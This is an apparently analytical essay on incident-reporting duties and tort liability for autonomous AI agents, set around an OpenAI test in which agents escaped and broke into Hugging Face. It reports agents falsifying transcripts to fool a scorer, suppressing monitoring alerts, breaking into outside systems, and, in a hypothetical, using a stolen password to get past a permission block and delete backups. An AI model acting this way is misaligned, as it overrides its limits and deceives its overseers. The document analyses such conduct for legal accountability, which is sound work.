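The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident". *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill became law, lists four categories.

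| Category in SB 53 | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the law also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
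| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

In September 2025 legislators narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, partly by limiting certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. Two of the four categories now require death or bodily injury. Without that condition, the break-in would fit the plain wording of the loss-of-control category. Legislators had a reason to require injury, which is easy to identify and hard for a company to dispute, but a company can lose control of hundreds of agents for days without anyone being injured.

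The deception category requires no injury, and it fits the incident more closely than the emergency office's statement suggests. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The committee's analysis describes a narrower exclusion, which applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym tested whether models could exploit software, and OpenAI did not design it to test whether they would falsify their transcripts.

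There are two good objections to this argument. First, the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer, which is not obviously one of the developer's controls. Second, someone has to decide that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" about loss of control, which supports that conclusion, but the developer makes the initial judgement and has little incentive to decide against itself. The argument also assumes that OpenAI used enough computation on at least one of the models to make it a frontier model under SB 53.

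If the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of discovering it. Counted from 20 July, that deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be brief. Under the text published by the legal database CounselStack, it includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The emergency office must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reporting section does not give the office power to stop a test, and it does not list the victim among those who may receive the report.

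State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. The bill's text supports his claim, though he has an interest in making it. SB 1047 covered cases where a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not that harm happened.

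### The same break-in under other laws

| Law | Was a report due in July 2026? | What if the law had fully applied? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, the duty did not yet apply | Still no, because the test agents were not a high-risk system on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Arguably yes, by 25 July | The same |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not. If the event did qualify, the limit would be 72 hours |
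| Illinois SB 315 | No, it takes effect at the start of 2027 | Probably not, if regulators read its definition as California reads its own |

Article 73 would not have covered OpenAI's tests even if it had taken effect earlier, because it applies to high-risk systems on the EU market and OpenAI was testing models in its own research environment. It would cover the retailer's hiring agent from December 2027, but usually not a general coding agent that wipes a customer's database.

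The EU's duties for general-purpose models are more promising. They have applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Article 55 requires the makers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving the model. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so the deadline was 25 July.

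OpenAI could object that the model mainly responsible was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and according to OpenAI's technical report, one agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could also argue that stolen credentials and five exposed datasets are not a "serious incident" under the Act. But the code sets a separate deadline for cyberattacks, which suggests that its drafters expected companies to report them. The Act's confidentiality rules would protect such a report, so outsiders might not know whether OpenAI had filed one.

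New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a broad definition of reportable incidents, similar to the one in SB 1047, that would probably have covered the break-in. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, so New York will require faster reports of a much smaller set of events. The Illinois law imposes similar duties. A shorter deadline or an annual audit would not make up for a definition that leaves out intrusions without injuries.

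By contrast, ordinary data-breach law would have required the victim, Hugging Face, to notify a data protection authority if the exposed datasets contained Europeans' personal data. The report would normally have been due within 72 hours, even though Hugging Face could not identify the agents that attacked it.

### What companies disclosed

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after finding the connection, faster than any of these laws would have required. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. Disclosure took much longer in cases where no victim was investigating.

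In May, OpenAI's agents started writing on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents left roughly 17,000 posts. Outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages and published the story in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that no US transparency law passed so far would cover such events. OpenAI promised a voluntary framework and wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported.

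On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of them.

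The figures are hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. One agent that opens a forbidden web page and 700 agents that attack a company might each count as one incident. The number of victims is a separate measure. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI said on 30 September it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. OpenAI sent them where its models had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

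OpenAI responded that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The company pointed to its technical report, the independent report, the notices and its new disclosure framework, and said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI does not dispute either figure in the quoted statement. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so a court may have to settle how many incidents there were and what happened in them.

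Other states also had to ask for information after the event. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI had kept it internal. An early report to the authorities could have prevented this confusion.

OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic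 judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's incidents either. They are a particularly clear case because they involved no concealment. The only category of incident in the California law that doesn't require harm requires deception, so it excludes an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer and accurately records every step.

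The company testing a model may also be different from the one that developed it. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found its models acting outside the tests' intended boundaries. SB 53 makes the developer responsible for reporting, but the developer may depend on the tester to tell it what happened.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log near misses systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for this, because the earlier warnings were near misses.

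Suppose the law had required a report whenever an agent obtained access that its developer had tried to block. OpenAI's internal team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May, so a 15-day deadline would have expired around 10 June, a month before the break-in. A 15-day deadline counted from the alert on 27 June would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A 72-hour deadline counted from that alert would have fallen on 30 June.

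These dates assume that the reporting period starts when any employee sees the problem. If it starts only when a responsible manager understands the problem's significance, OpenAI might have had no deadline until 20 July. Legislators would have to settle this point, since otherwise companies with poor internal communication would get more time to report. An early report would have achieved little unless somebody at the authority understood it and could press OpenAI to stop the test.

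A serious objection is that the reports could overwhelm the authority that reviews them. Suppose one company's agents perform a million tasks a day and exceed their permissions in one task out of 10,000, which produces 100 reports a day. If each report takes two hours to review, the authority needs 25 full-time reviewers for that company alone. Most reports would concern trivial events, such as an agent opening the wrong folder, and a report of another incident like the Hugging Face one could wait a week for review.

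Regulators could avoid this by asking for monthly totals of minor events and individual reports of a few serious kinds. One obvious kind is an agent entering another organisation's system without permission. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in and all four of Anthropic's incidents without anyone having to estimate catastrophic risk first. Regulators could sensibly add falsified logs and cases where an agent regains access after the developer has blocked it, since both suggest that the company's own controls are failing.

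Such a system should also cover incidents that do cause harm. In July 2026 a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classified press reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire databases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) labels the event an "incident" because the harm was real and the AI's role was pivotal. The monitor calls events that could have led to harm "hazards". An AI system generated the label from press coverage, so it cannot replace an investigation, but the distinction between incidents and hazards is useful. SB 53 would not require a report of the deleted databases, because nobody was injured and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

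Confidentiality is the other main objection. A detailed report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, or reveal how a company trains its models. Publicity can also make companies less forthcoming. Wijk and colleagues say they were conscious of this while negotiating the text of their report, because a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. California is now quoting OpenAI's admission about 80 incidents against the company in a lawsuit, which may make lawyers at other companies more wary of disclosure.

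SB 53 protects companies by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual summary with anonymised, combined figures. Without access to the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the system works. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

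Different audiences can receive different reports. A regulator could receive the technical details in confidence and publish the number of incidents of each type by company, while the developer immediately notifies any organisation whose systems its agents have entered. OpenAI's 100 notices suggest that notifying affected organisations is practical. Immediate notice would have mattered more to Hugging Face than a report to the state, although OpenAI could not have given it before learning what its agents had done.

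Reports also depend on employees being willing to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to Duball. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the break-in. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but it does not list independent evaluators among the protected recipients.

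## Who pays when an autonomous system causes harm

Compensation for people harmed by a company's agent depends mostly on tort law, the rules under which one party can sue another for causing a loss. Laws that require incident reports to public authorities do not make the company compensate those people.

Suppose a furniture maker with twelve employees pays a bookkeeping firm to keep its accounts. The firm uses an AI agent that it bought from a software company, and the agent runs on a model from a large AI laboratory. The firm tells the agent to remove duplicate invoices from the furniture maker's online storage. The agent mistakes five years of original invoices for duplicates and deletes them. A permission setting blocks it from the backup, so it finds an administrator's password in an old email and deletes the backup as well. Rebuilding the records costs the furniture maker $60,000.

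The furniture maker's simplest claim is against the bookkeeping firm for breach of contract. But the contract may limit damages to a year's fees, perhaps $8,000, and a court might apply the same limit to other claims against the firm. The furniture maker has no contract with the software company or the laboratory, so it would have to sue them in tort, for which American law offers three main routes.

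| Route | Likely defendant | What the furniture maker must prove | Where autonomy makes proof harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any of the three companies | The company owed it a duty of care, took too little care and so caused the loss | Whether anyone could foresee what the agent did, and whether more care would have prevented it |
| Product liability | The software company, perhaps the laboratory | A defect in the agent caused the loss | Whether one bad decision shows a defect, when the same agent may do the next job correctly |
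| Vicarious liability | The bookkeeping firm | Somebody working for the firm committed a wrong within the scope of the work | Whether software can commit a wrong at all, and how far its authority went |

### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

Negligence is the default route. The victim has to show that a developer or user failed to act as a reasonable person would, as Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains. Courts sometimes decide what was reasonable with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose cost (B) was lower than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

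B < P × L

Suppose the bookkeeping firm could have prevented the whole $60,000 loss by making an offline copy of the records for $300. If agents wrongly delete records in 1% of such jobs, the expected loss is 0.01 × $60,000 = $600, which is more than the price of the copy, so the firm was negligent. If they do so in 0.1% of jobs, the expected loss is $60, and a reasonable firm could have skipped the copy. The break-even rate is 0.5%.

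Often nobody knows whether an agent's failure rate is above or below that point. Suppose the software company tested the agent on 200 similar jobs without a single wrongful deletion. An agent that fails in 1.5% of jobs would pass this test about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1.5%, which would make the expected loss about $900, three times the cost of the copy. The company would need about 600 jobs without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.5%, and might have to start again whenever it replaced the model. In court, this uncertainty hurts the furniture maker, which has the burden of proof.

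The formula is more useful when a precaution is very cheap. A $3 copy is worth making if the agent fails in at least one job in 20,000, and a court would need little evidence to decide that. Negligence law is therefore clearer about backups and permissions than about whether the laboratory should have spent another three months on testing.

The software company may reply that nobody could have foreseen an agent using a password from an old email. American courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not every step that led to it. After incidents such as the Kiro outage, a company would struggle to argue that an agent deleting data is unforeseeable. *Position*, a paper on AI agents and liability from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that technical research can help courts by identifying foreseeable harms and reasonable steps against them. As researchers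 publish more failures each year, companies would find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen those failures.

Causation is harder to prove because even a careful company's agent will sometimes fail. The furniture maker has to show that more care would have prevented this particular deletion, which the think tank interface considers difficult because agents' decisions are inherently unpredictable. Courts normally ask whether the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. If better testing would have had a 40% chance of exposing the fault, the furniture maker would get nothing, but at 60% it would get the full $60,000.

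Herbosch proposes borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. When a doctor's carelessness may have changed the outcome, some courts award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. The furniture maker would get 40% of $60,000, or $24,000. This is fairer than awarding all or nothing, but somebody still has to estimate the 40%, and most of the evidence is in the software company's files.

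Courts could also infer carelessness from what happened. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light. A court may reasonably find fault without examining the software. Ramakrishnan wants a similar rule for AI models in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. If a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, or does something closely analogous to a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. An agent that deletes originals when told to delete duplicates would probably meet this test. The rule would help the victim less if the instruction had been to delete "old files we don't need", because the agent might have made a defensible choice.

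American negligence law poses another obstacle, which has little to do with autonomy. It often doesn't let people sue strangers for purely financial loss, and it is unsettled whether deleted data counts as damaged property. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. That might cover a model that uses somebody's password to get around a permission setting, but probably not one that mistakes an original for a duplicate.

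### When an agent counts as a defective product

American product liability law distinguishes between manufacturing and design defects. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular item, such as a hairline crack in a bottle, and the manufacturer pays even if it was careful. A design defect affects every item, and the victim usually has to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer. That means weighing the cost of a safer design against the risks it would reduce, much as in the Hand formula.

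Herbosch points out that most harmful AI outputs come from training, so courts usually treat them as design defects. The furniture maker therefore loses most of the advantage of strict liability. Every customer's copy of the agent runs on the same model, so there is no sound copy to compare with a faulty one. The furniture maker could argue instead that a safer design was practical, such as one that stops the agent from using any password its user has not given it.

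*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. This would work if the laboratory had decided to remove every example of software bypassing permissions and its filter had missed thousands of them. The data would then depart from the laboratory's own specification, as a cracked bottle does. But if the laboratory never thought of removing such examples, the data is what it intended to use. A court would then have to decide what counts as adequate data, which would bring back most of the difficulties of negligence. The furniture maker would also have to connect one deletion to a particular fault in an enormous dataset.

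Manufacturers also have a duty to warn. If the software company had told customers to keep an offline copy and the bookkeeping firm had ignored the warning, the firm should probably pay. Herbosch makes a similar argument about doctors who rely on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. A user's responsibility should depend on how well they could understand the risk, so a warning that an agent "may take unexpected actions" should not protect the software company much.

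Courts have started to apply these rules to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died after using a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed in 2025, including claims based on the product's design, but did not decide who was right. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) note in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, an analysis from the law firm Jones Walker, that the court did not need to decide whether the system was conscious or a legal person.

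### Vicarious liability and the limits of an agent's authority

If a human bookkeeper had deleted the records, the firm would normally have to pay, even if it had trained and supervised the bookkeeper well. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Deleting the wrong files is a careless way of doing an assigned task, so it falls within that scope. Even using the password probably would fall within it, since a human who did this would have been trying to finish the job.

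This rule is hard to extend to software, because the employer is liable only if somebody has committed a wrong. The law imposes duties on people and companies, and an AI agent is neither. Kolt cites the standard American definition of agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A court could ask whether the agent's conduct would have been careless if a human had done the same thing, but that comparison is awkward for an agent that makes half as many mistakes as a human bookkeeper but some that no human would make.

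Legislators could remove the first difficulty by giving agents legal duties. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose doing this without necessarily making agents legal persons. An agent that broke such a duty would have committed a wrong, and its user could be held responsible for it.

The scope of an agent's authority would still be uncertain. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, and asks whether the instruction implies any limits on how the agent does it. Axios reports a smaller case in Australia, in which a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. If the user were treated strictly as the agent's employer, he would pay for a hack he had not requested and might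 never have approved. That seems harsh for a consumer but reasonable for a business that uses agents to make money.

Kolt mainly questions what liability would achieve. Employers can influence human workers through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. An AI agent has no salary to lose, its decisions may be impossible to interpret, and it may act too fast for anyone to monitor. This is a good argument against expecting liability to improve the agent's individual decisions. The argument is weaker for decisions the bookkeeping firm still makes itself, since the prospect of a $60,000 bill would give the firm a reason to choose a reliable agent and limit the agent's access.

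The best-known case about responsibility for a chatbot did not address most of these questions. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, because the airline had been careless about the accuracy of the information on its website. Lee and colleagues describe the case as a straightforward consumer dispute that does not bind American courts. Still, the bookkeeping firm would be unwise to argue that its agent alone is to blame.

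The word "agent" has a different sense in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, which sells human resources software, led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday itself was the employers' agent under discrimination law, because they had delegated the rejection of applicants to it. In May 2025 she allowed his age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. If Mobley's theory succeeds, applicants could sue the company that sells a hiring tool as well as the employer that uses it. The furniture maker could not use this theory, because it depends on the wording of discrimination statutes.

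### What California's AB 316 changes

In California, AB 316 would stop all three companies from blaming the agent's autonomy for the furniture maker's loss. But it preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The California Legislature's *AB 316* shows that the state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence.

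The software company therefore can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent decided this on its own, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen an agent using that password. These arguments are so similar that a good lawyer could often turn the first into the second. The statute settles a point of principle, but it doesn't create strict liability or make a difficult case much easier to win.

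The principle has academic support. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, call AI systems "phantom agents" because they affect legal rights without being legal persons. As Lee and colleagues summarise their paper, autonomy does not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and infer a person's intentions from conduct. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

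- how far the system went beyond what a person told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles
- whether its designers meant people to trust or depend on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- where the company used it, including whether the setting was high-risk

The agent that deleted the backup scores highly on the first two, because it went well beyond removing duplicates and continued after a permission setting had blocked it. If a court treated the deletion as intentional, the furniture maker might be able to sue for deliberate interference with its property and perhaps seek punitive damages.

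Gervais and Nay are right that the law can assign responsibility without deciding whether a machine has a mind. Their factors help a court describe what the agent did, but are much less help in deciding which of the three companies should be held responsible. Courts have not adopted the factors as a test. The remaining problem is mostly a lack of evidence, and rejecting the autonomy defence does not solve it.

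Srinivasan lists ways for legislators to divide liability when several developers' agents act together, and the choice could greatly change how much the furniture maker recovers. Suppose a court holds the software company 50% responsible, the bookkeeping firm 30% and the laboratory 20%, and the software company is bankrupt. If each defendant pays only its own share, the furniture maker recovers $30,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full $60,000 from the laboratory, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. This rule protects victims, but it may also lead lawyers to sue whichever company has the most money.

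### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does not require victims of defective software to prove carelessness. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved by one day. An agent that a company released in November 2026 and has barely changed since would remain under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software.

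Several provisions suit agents well:

- **Changes after release.** A court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was software under its control, such as an update or a missing safety update.
- **Evidence.** Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
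- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant can try to prove otherwise.
- **Several companies.** The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product, which could include the developer of the model inside an agent. The victim can claim the full amount from either.

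If an agent deletes originals instead of duplicates, that might also count as an "obvious malfunction", which is another ground for presuming a defect. The directive therefore addresses much of what makes a claim difficult under American law.

But the directive would not compensate the furniture maker, because only natural persons can claim and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If the owner had also kept family photographs in the same storage, the directive could cover the cost of recovering them, but not the five years of invoices. It also covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, which leaves out much of the harm that office agents are likely to do. It would not help a family that lost a flat because of a housing agent's ranking, or an applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejected.

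Two defences could also matter. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer might use this defence for a model that behaved well in every known test but caused harm later. A manufacturer is also not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, and the directive defines putting into service as first use in the EU. If an agent escaped from a test in California and destroyed a European's private files, its developer could probably rely on this second defence.

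### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which could have helped the furniture maker. It covered claims for carelessness under national law, including claims by businesses. Herbosch describes its central idea as a presumption of causality, under which the court would assume that the fault had caused the harm once the victim had proved both. The furniture maker would still have had to prove that one of the companies was at fault, but not that better testing would have prevented this deletion.

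The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). He said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

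After that summer's incidents, several members of parliament wanted the law back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead parliament's work on the 2026 changes to the AI Act, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

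Kokalari is right that parts of the AI Act do not apply yet, so nobody knows how well they will work. But those provisions are not meant to compensate anyone. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, told Tech Policy Press that a fine can punish a violation while the victim gets nothing. Van Sparrentak's demand also addresses a real gap, because a developer that never released its agent in the EU has a defence. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would leave victims to prove fault, which is hard when the company that ran the test is on another continent.

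### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI will test whether existing law can hold a developer liable for agents that escaped from a test. The Attorney General is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law against public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. The suit does not rely on negligence or product liability.

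These laws let the state avoid some of the furniture maker's difficulties, because it does not have to prove how much Hugging Face lost or identify which agent did what. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If the court finds those statements misleading, the state could win part of the case without the court settling any question about autonomy.

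The complaint still relies heavily on foreseeability, calling the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*), and the same principle underlies AB 316.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. Xinhua reports that it also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted counted as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000. If the court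 instead counted each user OpenAI had misled, the penalties for a million users could be up to $5 billion. The court order may matter more than the penalties, because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out is a fair complaint about enforcement but a weaker legal defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats whose owners had not fitted them with radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be careless. If every major laboratory has seen the problem, as OpenAI says, each of them will also find it harder to call the problem unforeseeable. OpenAI also points to reports, notices and new safeguards, but these matter more to whether the court still needs to order changes than to whether OpenAI broke the law in July.

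Public nuisance is the less certain of the two claims. California courts accepted it against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in a 2021 opioid case, partly because such claims could make manufacturers liable for almost anything. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation as well as public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

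None of this would necessarily compensate Hugging Face. Restitution returns money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and OpenAI did not obtain money from Hugging Face by breaking into its servers. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own suit to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

### Liability and research into risks

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best basis for AI tort law because it is flexible and accounts for AI's benefits to society. But he thinks relying on liability alone would be inadequate and in some ways counterproductive, because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

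Under the Hand formula, a court weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and severity of the harm it would prevent. Suppose the laboratory finds that its model bypasses permission settings 2% of the time and releases it anyway. The furniture maker can then use that number in court. If nobody measures the rate, the furniture maker has to estimate it without access to the laboratory's internal tests.

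California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own reports that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state has good reason to use this evidence, but lawyers at other laboratories will have noticed, and some may advise against publishing similar studies.

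Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is more optimistic. He told Axios that negligence law can push companies to strengthen their testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. He and Ramakrishnan may both be right, but about different risks. Liability encourages companies to run well-known tests, because skipping one looks careless in court. It gives them little reason to look for dangers that nobody has described yet, which may be the most important ones with new models. Ramakrishnan concludes that public bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating these risks before harm occurs.

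### The gap for model developers

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of their models. The furniture maker's case supports this, because the laboratory never dealt with the furniture maker, did not choose the agent's tools and can blame the software company's design. The EU directive also gives a component's maker a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product.

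Product liability also applies unevenly to developers. Ramakrishnan identifies problems with applying it when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, gives customers private access, or uses the model only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were a case of internal use, since OpenAI had not sold anyone the experimental model involved.

Agency law has a similar gap, because courts have no clear basis for treating an AI agent's developer as one of its principals. The Regulatory Review reports that the legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they continue to influence an agent after a user starts instructing it. Developers might configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with them, without the user ever seeing this setting. Lee would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover such developers.

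Herbosch and Rossini disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Herbosch thinks existing law needs only targeted changes, but he also thinks developers are generally best placed to prevent harm, and wants to hold them more accountable when a system is too complex for its users to understand. Most capable agents are that complex, so his targeted changes would have to be quite broad.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

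Under strict liability, the furniture maker would have to prove only that the agent caused the loss, so a court would not need to know the probability of failure. A company that pays for every wrongful deletion has a reason to estimate that probability as well as it can and to buy any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents. The company would also have less reason to avoid researching the risk, because it would pay whether or not it had known about it. Some reason would remain, since the research could help victims prove that the company's agent caused their losses.

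Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil has elsewhere argued for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

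The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a simpler rule, under which whoever runs a model is responsible for everything it does, including under criminal law. Google would be liable for a Chinese company's model if it ran that model on its own hardware, and a private person would be liable for a model they ran at home. The advantage is that someone is always liable. But the person at home may be unable to pay, and may know far less about the model than the laboratory that trained it, which would owe nothing.

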